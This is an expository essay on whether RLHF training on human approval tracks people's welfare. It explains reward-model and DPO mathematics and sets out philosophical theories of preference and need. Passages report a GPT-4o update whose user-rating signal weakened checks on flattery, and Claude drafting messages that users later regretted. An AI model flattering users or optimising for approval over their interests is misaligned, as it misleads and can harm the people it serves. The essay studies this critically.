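# Whether training on human approval can track what is good for people

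## How human approval becomes a training signal

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, programs that developers first train to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. With only that training, a model writes fluently but follows instructions poorly, so developers train it further. Much of this later training has relied on people's judgements of which answer they like better. The standard technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers collect these judgements, train a second model to predict them, and then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. RLHF did a great deal to make language models usable as assistants. But it trains them to produce answers people approve of, and what people approve of when asked may not be what makes their lives go well.

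Suppose a user has quarrelled with a friend and asks a chatbot whether to send an angry message. Reply A agrees that the friend behaved badly and drafts the message. Reply B asks what the user wants from the friendship and points to the user's own part in the quarrel. The user sees both and picks one.

If the user picks A, they are expressing approval, which is a favourable judgement of an answer at the moment they are asked for one. What they would prefer on reflection can be different. An informed preference is the one a person would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. Here, those facts include how the friend will take the message and what lay behind the remark that started the quarrel. A user who knew all that might well choose B, but might still choose A if the friend had behaved badly.

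Welfare, or well-being, is how well a person's life goes for that person. Some philosophers hold that it consists entirely in getting what one would prefer on reflection, and others deny this. In practice, welfare and reflective preference can at least seem to differ. The user sends the message, the friend apologises, and the friendship is sounder for it, so reply A raised the user's welfare, although a careful adviser with the same information would have advised against sending anything.

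A need is narrower than welfare, because it is something a person will be harmed by lacking, whether or not they want it. Close company is plausibly a need, and this particular friendship is one satisfier, or way of meeting it. Losing the friendship would leave the need unmet for a user with nobody else, but not for a user with a dozen close friends. The two users may still type the same question and give the same rating, so the training signal may not reflect this difference.

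In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They describe a group of about 50 similar cases, in which users sent romantic interests, relatives and former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many regretted it immediately, and some wrote "it wasn't me". Such cases were very rare in the data, though the method could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation.

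### Collecting the comparisons

RLHF began outside language, when Paul Christiano and colleagues used it in 2017 to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. From 2019, several groups applied it to summarising text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI extended it to general-purpose assistants in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They started with GPT-3, a language model trained without RLHF, and produced a family of models they called InstructGPT.

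The researchers trained GPT-3 in three steps. First, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, contractors ranked four to nine of the system's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairwise comparisons, which the researchers used to train a reward model that predicts which answer people will favour. Finally, they used the reward model's score as the reward in reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error that makes higher-scoring answers more probable.

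The contractors preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. This main result measures approval, but Ouyang and colleagues also measured other qualities. On tasks where an answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% of the time against 41%). So training on approval can also improve other qualities, at least when raters can notice them and are told to look for them.

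### Fitting the reward model

Write $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for an answer. The reward model gives each pair a single number $r(x,y)$. To connect these numbers to people's choices, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, on which the probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as:

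$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. As the gap grows, the probability climbs towards one. Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. With $y_w$ for the answer that won a comparison and $y_l$ for the one that lost, the quantity to minimise is

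$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

which is the average surprise of the model at the raters' choices.

Suppose that 70% of raters choose reply A, the one that drafts the angry message. Seven comparisons in ten push A's score up relative to B's, and three push it down. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability that a rater prefers A equals the observed share. Setting $\sigma(r_A - r_B) = 0.7$ gives a reward gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, which is the log of the odds that a rater will prefer A.

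By this point, much of the information about people's preferences has been lost. A gap of 0.85 fits two populations equally well: one in which 70% of people firmly want A and 30% firmly want B, and one in which everyone wavers and chooses A 70% of the time. The gap also doesn't measure how much was at stake for those who chose B.

The scale also has no zero point. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a given prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the policy that training should produce. The comparison shows that raters like A better than B, but not whether either reply was good. The gap could have been the same 0.85 if both replies had been bad for the user.

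In real data, a pair of answers usually has only one vote, so the 70% isn't visible. Ouyang and colleagues report that, to save money, they collected only one contractor's judgment for most comparisons. The division of opinion then has to be inferred from many similar prompts. When they measured agreement separately, their training contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair of answers divided opinion equally, that rate would mean a split of about 84 to 16. At 70 to 30, two randomly chosen raters agree only 58% of the time, so the quarrel would be more contested than their average case. Advice about friends probably is more contested than a summary of a news article.

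### Optimising the policy

Researchers call the system in training the policy, written $\pi$, because they treat it as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The aim of the last step is a policy with high average reward. If reward were the only aim, the best policy would put all its probability on whichever answer scored highest, and some of the highest scores would be errors of the reward model. Developers therefore add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the one that came out of the imitation step:

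$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The term $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when the policy matches the original model and grows as the policy favours answers that the original model would rarely have given. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is only accurate on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy tends to collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

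This problem has an exact solution. At the best policy, no shift of probability from one answer to another can raise the total, and that condition holds only if $r(x,y) - \beta \ln\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ takes the same value for every answer. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The result was known before Rafailov and colleagues used it, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) still starts from the same equation. Mathematicians call this operation an exponential tilt. Take the original model's probabilities, multiply each by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$, and rescale.

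For the two replies to the quarrel, $Z(x)$ drops out as soon as one looks at the odds:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times \left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The multiplier is $(7/3)^2$, about 5.4, at $\beta = 0.5$ and $(7/3)^{10}$, about 4,800, at $\beta = 0.1$. The table shows how often the optimal policy would produce A, assuming that A and B are the only possible replies and that the original model was equally likely to produce either.

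| Raters choosing A | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |

At $\beta = 1$ the policy reproduces the vote, so seven users in ten get the drafted message and three get the awkward question. Below 1 it exaggerates the majority's preference. At $\beta = 0.1$ it almost always produces A, and the 30% of raters who preferred B have almost no effect on what users receive. When $\beta$ is this small, the original model's preferences offer little protection. If the original model had instead produced B nine times as often as A, the optimal policy would still favour B at $\beta = 0.5$, giving A 38% of the time, but at $\beta = 0.1$ it would give A 99.8% of the time.

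Developers have used lower values of $\beta$ than any in the table. Ouyang and colleagues set it to 0.02 for InstructGPT. At the optimum, even a 51 to 49 split would then have the policy producing A 88% of the time. The calculation shows the direction and strength of the training pressure, but it doesn't measure how InstructGPT behaves. Real training runs for a limited number of steps and need not come near the optimum, a real chatbot chooses among countless answers, and a reward model trained on single votes may well miss such a small gap.

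The arithmetic also works the same way whether the raters' preference is good or bad. If 70% of raters had chosen B, the same exponent would have multiplied the odds of B by 4,800, and people who care about the user's friendships might welcome that. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, treats RLHF as an exponential tilt of this kind and shows that tilting raises welfare when the reward matches true quality and the objective stays fixed. When the reward departs from true quality, tilting can amplify the error. When different uses call for different qualities, concentrating the system on one fixed weighting makes it less adaptable.

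Many developers now skip the separate reward model. The method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, direct preference optimization or DPO, turns the equation for $\pi^*$ around so that it expresses the reward in terms of the policy, and substitutes the result into the Bradley-Terry formula. $Z(x)$ cancels, because only differences in reward matter, and what remains is a loss that one can minimise on the comparisons directly:

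$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This is simpler and takes less compute, with no reinforcement learning. The difference doesn't matter here because the objective is the same. If 70% of the comparisons favour A, the loss is lowest at the same multiplier, $(7/3)^{1/\beta}$.

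### Who does the rating

The same formulas apply wherever the comparisons come from, but the meaning of the result depends on their source. A rater is any person or AI system whose judgement is used in training, and a paid annotator, an angry user and another AI system would judge the two replies from very different positions.

Hired annotators follow written guidelines. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, selected them with a test of how well they recognised harmful or sensitive content, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The contractors had to judge more than whether they liked an answer. For the final evaluations, they were told to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, with harm including psychological and social harm. If two answers were about equally helpful, they were to consider which was more likely to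 harm the user. An annotator who followed those instructions could easily rank B above A. When labelling the training data, however, contractors were told to put helpfulness to the user first, and a user who asks about an angry message and gets one has, in a straightforward sense, been helped.

The annotators' larger handicap was that they had not written most of the prompts and could not see the circumstances behind them, so they had to guess what the user meant. At one stage Ouyang and colleagues asked them to mark whether an answer was potentially harmful, but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use the answer. The researchers say that they aligned their models to the preferences of a particular group of paid workers and, through the guidelines, to their own preferences. They do not claim that either group is the right source of preferences.

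Users know at least some of their own circumstances. The person who quarrelled with a friend knows the friend, the history and the tone of voice, which an annotator in another country can't see. Chatbots collect users' verdicts mostly through a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI names these clicks as one of the ways it teaches its models to apply its principles. A click carries less information than a ranking. The user normally sees one reply, so a thumbs-up for A doesn't compare it with B, which the user never read. The data also leave out users who don't click. A user asking about a quarrel usually clicks while still angry.

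In a third arrangement, a language model compares the answers instead of a person. The developer writes down principles, and the model marks which answer in each pair fits them better. Rafailov and colleagues describe this as a way to produce extra comparisons in which people supply only a written rubric. If the rubric includes the user's long-term interests, the model may favour B every time, however many users would have chosen A. Human approval still plays a part, because somebody at the company approved the rubric, and the judging models that Rafailov and colleagues have in mind had already been trained on human feedback.

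It is hard to tell from outside how much each source contributes today. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the most detailed public account from a large developer. It describes training models to imitate ideal responses written by people or by existing models, and then applying reinforcement learning. The reward signals reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the company's published specification of model behaviour, and whether users like them. OpenAI says the relative weighting of these signals shapes the model's behaviour, but it does not publish the weights. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

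Accounts from Anthropic are broadly similar. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work there, wrote in January 2026 that training after the text-prediction stage has moved well beyond human feedback alone, though human feedback still plays a central role. They wrote that this training often includes synthetic data that developers generate from specifications or "constitutions", which are documents setting out principles. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June 2026, Anthropic reports that it uses crowd workers for "preference selection", among other tasks, and that the later stages of training aim at the values in its constitution. The card's account of training does not specify how much of it relies on crowd workers' preferences or on the constitution.

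No leading chatbot in 2026 is trained only on which answers people like, but approval still plays a significant part in training. It enters through annotators' judgments, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the earlier training of AI judges. OpenAI also tests updates with a small number of users, and their thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences help it decide whether to release an update. This selects for approval too, although it does not appear in any reward formula.

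### What a system could be aligned with

Whether any of these signals is a good one depends on what it should indicate. "Alignment" usually means making an AI system act in accordance with something human, but people differ on what that something is. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six candidates, mainly for the case of one person using one system. Applied to the quarrel, they are roughly as follows.

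1. Instructions: the system does what the user tells it to do, so a request for an angry message produces an angry message.
2. Expressed intentions: the system does what the user means, which may be a message that wins an apology and keeps the friend.
3. Revealed preferences: the system does what the user's behaviour shows they prefer, so someone who has sent five such messages gets help with a sixth.
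4. Informed preferences: the system does what the user would want it to do if they were rational and informed.
5. Interests, or well-being: the system does what is best for the user, objectively speaking, whatever the user would say about it.
6. Values: the system does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that, and so what the user owes the friend counts too.

Gabriel moves down the list because he finds a problem at each stage. Following instructions literally gives people what they said, which may not be what they meant, as in the story of King Midas. Intentions can be misinformed or cruel. Behaviour reflects ignorance and addiction, and people who are deprived adjust to wanting less. Correcting for ignorance and bad reasoning helps, but the corrected preferences can't be observed, and a perfectly informed person may still want to harm themselves. An objective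 account of interests deals with much of this but doesn't settle how to weigh one person's interests against another's. Values can settle such conflicts in principle, but that requires deciding which values to use and who gets to choose them.

A rater's approval does not fit neatly on any of the six lines. A thumbs-up is behaviour, so it is closest to revealed preference, but it shows that the user liked a reply, not what the user prefers for the friendship. An annotator with guidelines on harm is guessing at someone else's interests. Ouyang and colleagues say they aimed at the user's intention, as the contractors inferred it, and chose this target for simplicity.

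## Welfare as the satisfaction of preferences

Gabriel lists preferences and well-being as separate targets for an AI system. Many economists and philosophers would merge the two, because they hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. If they are right, a training signal based on preferences is at least the right kind, and the remaining task is to collect it properly.

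The view became common in the twentieth century. In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, the philosopher Chris Heathwood traces part of its rise to economics. Early welfare economists such as A. C. Pigou thought welfare consisted of states of mind and measured it indirectly by what people would pay for things. Later economists dropped the states of mind and treated getting what one prefers as welfare itself.

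Philosophers in this tradition usually write about desires, while economists write about preferences. On the standard version of the theory, a desire is fulfilled if the desired thing happens, even if the person never finds out and feels nothing. Much of the theory's appeal comes from an idea Heathwood takes from the philosopher Peter Railton, that it is hard to believe one can benefit people by giving them things they don't care about and still wouldn't care about if they were rational and aware.

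### What people actually want

The simplest version counts the desires that people actually have. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, defends it in the following form. Getting something one wants for its own sake is good for one, and failing to get it is bad. The stronger the desire, the better or worse. The welfare in a life is the sum of these amounts, which one can write as

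$$W = \sum_{t}\Big(\sum_{d\,\in\,\text{fulfilled at }t} s_d \;-\; \sum_{d\,\in\,\text{frustrated at }t} s_d\Big)$$

where $t$ runs over the brief moments of the life and $s_d$ is the strength of desire $d$ at that moment. The person must still want the thing while getting it. Fame that arrives after one has stopped caring about fame adds nothing.

The obvious objection is that people want things that are bad for them. For example, a thirsty person may want to drink from a river without knowing it is polluted. Critics conclude that satisfying a desire doesn't always make someone better off, which the theory seems to rule out.

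Heathwood replies that "bad" has two senses here and that the objection fails on both. Drinking is bad all things considered, because the person's life goes worse than if they had stayed thirsty for a while. But the formula gives that result too, since being ill frustrates many later desires. To test whether drinking is also bad in itself, Heathwood compares only the few minutes after the drink, before any sickness, with the same minutes spent thirsty. The minutes with the drink are clearly better.

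The same reasoning applies to the user who has quarrelled with a friend. Suppose the user's desire to hit back has a strength of 8 and their desire for the friend's company has a strength of 3, in invented units. Sending the message fulfils the stronger desire for one evening. If it also ends the friendship, it frustrates the weaker desire on each of the next 100 evenings, and the total is 8 − 300 = −292. Staying silent and keeping the friend gives −8 + 300 = 292. So the user can sincerely prefer reply A, which drafts the message, and be much worse off for it, even on the theory of welfare that defers most to what people want.

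For approval to measure welfare on this theory, a rater would have to report a lifetime total for each of the two replies, covering every desire that the reply would fulfil or frustrate. A click reveals at most one desire, without its strength, and that desire may not count. The theory counts only desires for things wanted for their own sake, and the user probably wants the draft as a means to an apology or to feeling vindicated.

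Heathwood does not worry much about where desires come from. His example is a vacuum-powered haircutting device that someone wants only because of a late-night infomercial. If the desire fades when the device arrives, the purchase did the buyer no good, and if the purchase also broke the buyer's budget, it was bad all things considered. But if the buyer is glad to have the device and stays glad, Heathwood says it made the buyer better off, a conclusion he calls anti-paternalist.

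### What people would want if they knew more

Most preference theorists deal with mistakes differently, by counting informed preferences. The economist John Harsanyi held that what is good for someone can ultimately be judged only by that person's own wants and preferences, but he meant the preferences the person would have with "all the relevant factual information" and in the state of mind best suited to rational choice (quoted in Fumagalli 2025, *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*).

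That standard is very demanding, because the user would have to know both the friend's side of the quarrel and how the following years would go after each possible message. Fumagalli calls preferences of this kind ideal and doubts that they are a good basis for a theory of welfare. He defends a more modest standard, which he associates with the philosopher James Griffin. It counts the preferences people are able to form from accurate information and considered judgement, even if those preferences are incompletely informed and partly inconsistent. A rater might come close to meeting this standard by waiting until the next morning and asking a mutual friend what the remark was about. For approval given the night before to measure welfare, the rater would have to report the choice they would make the next morning, which is hard to do.

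Critics doubt that anyone can work out informed preferences from people's inconsistent choices. Fumagalli points to a method by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, who treat one option as better for a person than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. Suppose the user picks A at midnight and B, the reply that asks about the friendship, at breakfast. The method doesn't settle which reply is better unless one choice rested on a demonstrable mistake, such as misreading the friend's text, in which case that choice doesn't count. A training set that included only the midnight choice would not show that the user's choices conflicted.

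Griffin noticed a different problem, which is that what an informed person would want for themselves can be useless to the uninformed person who actually exists. He might want caviar if he fully appreciated it, but giving it to him now, with his untrained palate, would not benefit him. Railton's version, which philosophers call the ideal adviser theory, avoids this problem by asking what the informed self would want for the actual self. A fully informed user might want a long, frank conversation with the friend tonight, because they would know what to say. But the same informed self might advise the real user, who is furious and knows much less, to go to bed. A rater would have to report that advice, regardless of which reply they enjoyed reading.

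Nothing guarantees that the adviser is kind, though. Heathwood imagines an informed self who finds the actual person's ignorance pathetic and wishes them ill. One could stipulate that the adviser cares only about that person's welfare, but then the theory would be circular, because it would define what is good for someone as what a person who wanted their good would want for them.

Two philosophers have questioned whether the idea of a fully informed self makes sense. David Sobel argued in 1994 that comparing possible lives properly requires knowing what each is like from the inside, and that no single mind can hold all of this knowledge together. For example, not knowing why is part of the experience of losing a friend without explanation, so an adviser who knows why can't fully occupy that point of view. An adviser who lived through the lives in turn would bring memories of the earlier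 ones to the later ones. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that acquiring so much information would change people's personalities, making it unclear why the person who results should have authority over the original one. Murphy (1999) describes this worry as a difficulty for such theories, but not a decisive argument against them.

Fumagalli's modest standard avoids most of this problem, because a user who has slept and learned one new fact is plainly the same person. But because it requires less information, it also corrects fewer mistakes, and correcting mistakes is what made informed preferences attractive.

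### Preferences that seem to miss the person's own good

More information doesn't help if the problem is what the preference is about. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a disease thought to be fatal, and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit ever finding out. Parfit's desire is fulfilled, but his life doesn't seem to have gone better as a result.

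Heathwood surveys several replies. Mark Overvold proposed counting only desires for things that could not happen unless the person existed, which excludes the stranger's recovery. But it also excludes a fan's desire for their team to win, though a win can matter to a fan as much as anything in their own life. Heathwood has suggested that a fulfilled desire benefits people only if they are aware that it is fulfilled, but this implies that a spouse's affair does no harm if the other spouse never finds out. Others accept that the recovery does benefit Parfit.

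Hired annotators are in much the same position as Parfit. An annotator who ranks B above A because they hope a stranger will keep a friend will never hear of that stranger again. On most of these views, satisfying that preference does the annotator little or no good. Any good it does depends on the annotator having guessed correctly about the stranger. So a theory that defines welfare as the satisfaction of a person's own preferences doesn't directly support training on annotators' preferences about other people's conversations.

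A user's preferences can also aim at something other than their own good. The philosopher Robert Adams pointed out that people sometimes do what is worse for themselves, with full knowledge, out of honesty or regard for others. A user may choose B because it is fairer to the friend, even though losing the friend would be a relief.

In Parfit's best-known case, he offers to inject someone with an addictive drug. The person will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, which Parfit will supply for free. On the formula above, each morning adds a large positive number, so the person should accept, but Parfit expected that few people would.

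One reply is to count only desires that people want to have. That deals with the addict, but it would also make the lives of animals, and of people who never reflect on their desires, worth nothing to them. Parfit preferred to count only preferences about one's life as a whole or a large part of it. But not everybody has such preferences, and it isn't obvious that they should always outweigh smaller ones. Heathwood suggests separating what people find truly appealing from what they are merely disposed to pursue. The addict reaches for the drug each morning, but as Parfit describes the case, nothing about it attracts them. If only genuine attraction counts, records of behaviour are weak evidence of welfare. For example, the log of a user who opens a chatbot every night to go over the quarrel again would look the same whether they enjoy doing so or just can't stop.

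The hardest cases for preference theories are probably adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to poor options. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), modelled them on the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want what one can have, which may be sensible. Amartya Sen argued that people who have been poor or subordinate for a long time often learn to want little, so a measure based on fulfilled desires understates how badly off they are. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), described malnourished women in rural India who had no reliable supply of clean water and voiced no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation differently.

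A preference theorist can reply to part of this. Dirty water causes illness, which frustrates desires that nobody has given up, so it still counts as a loss under the formula. Information can also help, as it seems to have done for the women Nussbaum describes. A person with better options would also often have more desires satisfied, and stronger ones. But a user might have friends who have always belittled them, be fully aware of this, and now want only for those friends to stay. That user might give a thumbs-up to any reply that advises another apology. No missing fact explains the rating, and the user no longer has a desire for respect that could be frustrated. Sen and Nussbaum took cases like this as a reason to judge lives partly by what people are able to do and be, whatever they have come to want.

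### Preferences as evidence of welfare

The philosopher Daniel Hausman gives preferences a smaller role, closer to the one they had for Pigou. Hausman (2011) argues in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare* that satisfying people's preferences does not constitute their well-being, even when the preferences are informed and rational. He defines a preference as a total comparative evaluation, which ranks alternatives by everything the person considers relevant. Loyalty, moral commitments and whims all affect this ranking along with self-interest, however well informed the person is.

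Hausman's view also reverses the order of explanation. In *Taking Preferences Seriously*, a review of Hausman's 2012 book on the subject, the economist Koen Decancq reports that Hausman draws a comparison with Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates holds that the gods love what is holy because it is holy. In the same way, a well-informed user who is looking after their own interests prefers one reply to another because it is better for them, and their preference doesn't make it better. Decancq had trouble with this argument because Hausman never defines what it is for something to be good for a person.

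Hausman and McPherson (2009) argue in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* that people's preferences reliably indicate what is good for them when they are concerned with their own interests and judge those interests reasonably well. They intend this to hold whatever welfare turns out to be. In *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, the philosopher Gil Hersch divides their position into three conditions.

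1. People have true beliefs about their alternatives.
2. They are competent judges of what is good for them.
3. They are choosing for their own benefit.

Hausman illustrates the importance of beliefs with Romeo, who takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead. His choice doesn't show that he prefers death to life with her. Likewise, if the user wrongly thinks the friend's remark was a deliberate insult, choosing A shows how they want to respond to a deliberate insult. The user may also be too angry to judge well, or may care more about punishing the friend than about being better off. An annotator, who judges for someone else, doesn't meet the third condition, so their rankings need a different defence.

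Hausman relies on platitudes, rather than a theory of what is good for people, to tell whether they judge well. Examples are that illness makes people worse off and enjoyment makes them better off. On Hersch's charitable reading, one looks at situations where platitudes settle what is good for people, finds the kinds of situation in which people choose accordingly, and then trusts their choices in similar situations where no platitude applies. A developer could use the same reasoning to conclude that users are mostly good judges of a recipe or a holiday plan, but may be worse judges of a message written in anger, which people are commonly advised to leave until morning.

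Hersch objects that the same argument supports other measures equally well, including surveys of life satisfaction and figures for life expectancy. Hausman's account gives no reason to favour people's choices when these measures disagree with them. Sarch (2015) adds that Hausman and McPherson still have to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or are the best evidence available. Fumagalli argues that it is hard to show that they are reliable without assuming some theory of welfare, and that the conditions for their reliability often aren't met, as Hausman has conceded. These are serious problems for an economist who wants to use preferences alone. They matter less to a developer who can collect several kinds of evidence, although the developer will still need some view of welfare when the evidence conflicts.

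If Hausman is right, the question about training changes. On the theories in which satisfied preferences constitute welfare, a rating can fail by misreporting the preferences that count, and the remedy is to elicit those preferences better. On Hausman's view, even a perfectly accurate report of what someone prefers, all things considered, can be misleading about their welfare. One has to ask how likely people are to prefer a reply when it is good for them and how likely when it isn't. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

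$$\frac{P(A\text{ is better}\mid \text{chose }A)}{P(B\text{ is better}\mid \text{chose }A)} = \frac{P(A\text{ is better})}{P(B\text{ is better})}\times\frac{P(\text{chose }A\mid A\text{ is better})}{P(\text{chose }A\mid B\text{ is better})}$$

Suppose A and B start out equally likely to be better for the user. If calm users pick the better reply 80% of the time, the last ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a choice of A makes it 80% likely that A is better. Now suppose angry users pick A 70% of the time whichever reply is better for them. The ratio is then 1, so their choices carry no information about their welfare, however many are collected. A reward model would still learn the same gap of 0.85 from these choices, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy would still produce A almost every time.

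### Preferences in AI alignment

AI researchers have mostly not said which of these views they hold. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most left "values" undefined and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in. The reviewers started from an existing critique of preference-based alignment, so they were not neutral, but it is fairly easy to check whether a paper defines its main term.

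In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a goal for a future superintelligent system. The system would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, and had become more like the people they wish they were, and it would act where those wishes coincide. This applies the informed-preference view to everyone at once. The main difficulty is that people's extrapolated wishes may conflict. The user and the friend might still want incompatible things after any amount of reflection, and one person's extrapolated wishes could depend on which facts they learned first. If the system acts only where there is wide agreement, it may be able to do little. If it goes further, somebody has to decide how to extrapolate and whose wishes prevail, which are the kind of value judgements the proposal was meant to avoid making in advance.

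*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed criticism of alignment with preferences. It describes a "preferentist" approach made up of four theses and notes that most work in the field assumes at least two of them.

The thesis most relevant to ratings is that people's behaviour approximately maximises the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent. Researchers usually allow for noise with a formula called Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice $c$ is proportional to $e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]}$. (This $\beta$ measures how reliably people choose what they prefer and is unrelated to the penalty in RLHF.) With two options, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that the formula treats people's errors as noise when they are systematic. Without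 further assumptions, researchers also cannot learn both people's preferences and their errors from behaviour, because the same behaviour fits a person trying to satisfy their preferences and one trying to frustrate theirs.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also deny that a single number can capture what people value. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and security under a dictatorship may think neither is better, but also not think they are equally good. They call this a preferential gap. A user torn between self-respect and an old friendship may be in the same position, but a side-by-side comparison makes them pick one reply, and the reward model then treats the pick as a ranking. The comparison also doesn't record why the user chose a reply. Some people choose a reply because it is kind and others because it is short, and these reasons would favor different replies next time.

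Another thesis is that rational agents maximise expected utility and that researchers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that an agent can be rational without maximising expected utility, and that the standard does not determine which preferences are acceptable. For example, an agent with consistent preferences could meet the standard while planning to ruin the friend.

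The remaining theses concern what an AI system should do. The first is that a system serving one person should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences. But preferences change over time and across contexts, so it is unclear whether the system should match what the person prefers at midnight or at breakfast. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that it meet the standards of a good assistant instead. The second thesis is that a system serving many people should maximise the satisfaction of their aggregate preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that adding up ratings may not track people's combined welfare, and that it confuses judgements under a particular norm, such as which answer is less harmful, with overall preferences. They propose that the people affected negotiate the system's standards instead.

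A philosopher could accept most of this criticism and still think welfare consists in satisfied preferences, because much of it is about how to infer preferences and what AI systems should do with them. Incommensurable values are harder to reconcile with that view, because Heathwood's sum requires every desire to have a strength on one scale. If some of a person's desires can't be compared in that way, their welfare has no single total.

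In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, John Tasioulas (2022) argues against preferences as a basis for ethics generally. His main target is the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who appears in his book *Human Compatible* to treat maximising the fulfilment of human preferences as the whole of morality. Tasioulas objects that, on this view, the preferences of enough bloodthirsty Roman spectators could justify feeding a few Christians to the lions. He adds that preferences can reflect prejudice, false information or adaptation to oppression, and that ethics has to ask what people should prefer. The lions example is an objection to adding up welfare without regard for rights, which a preference theory of welfare doesn't require. The points about false information and adaptation do apply to the theory of welfare itself, and counting only informed preferences deals with false information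 better than with adaptation.

Instead of preference satisfaction, Tasioulas proposes several distinct elements of well-being, including friendship, achievement, understanding and play. He thinks well-being lies largely in taking part in these successfully, which is why a government could not supply it by putting a happiness drug in the water. Suppose a chatbot keeps a user's friendship with someone going by writing all the user's messages, and the user is content with that. A preference theorist can say that most people want to take part in their friendships, so most people would lose something this way. On Tasioulas's account, even a user without that wish would be missing something.

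## Welfare as the meeting of needs

On Tasioulas's account, people can miss out on something good even if they never wanted it. Similarly, people can need things they don't want or know about. A child who refuses to eat vegetables still needs the vitamins in them, and a patient can need a drug that neither they nor their doctor has thought of. If meeting such needs is part of welfare, a chatbot could please its users for years and still leave some of their needs unmet.

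Philosophers who write about needs usually claim that a life with serious unmet needs goes badly, whatever the person thinks of it, and that other people have more reason to meet someone's needs than to give them what they merely want. Few claim that meeting needs is all there is to a good life.

### What makes something a need

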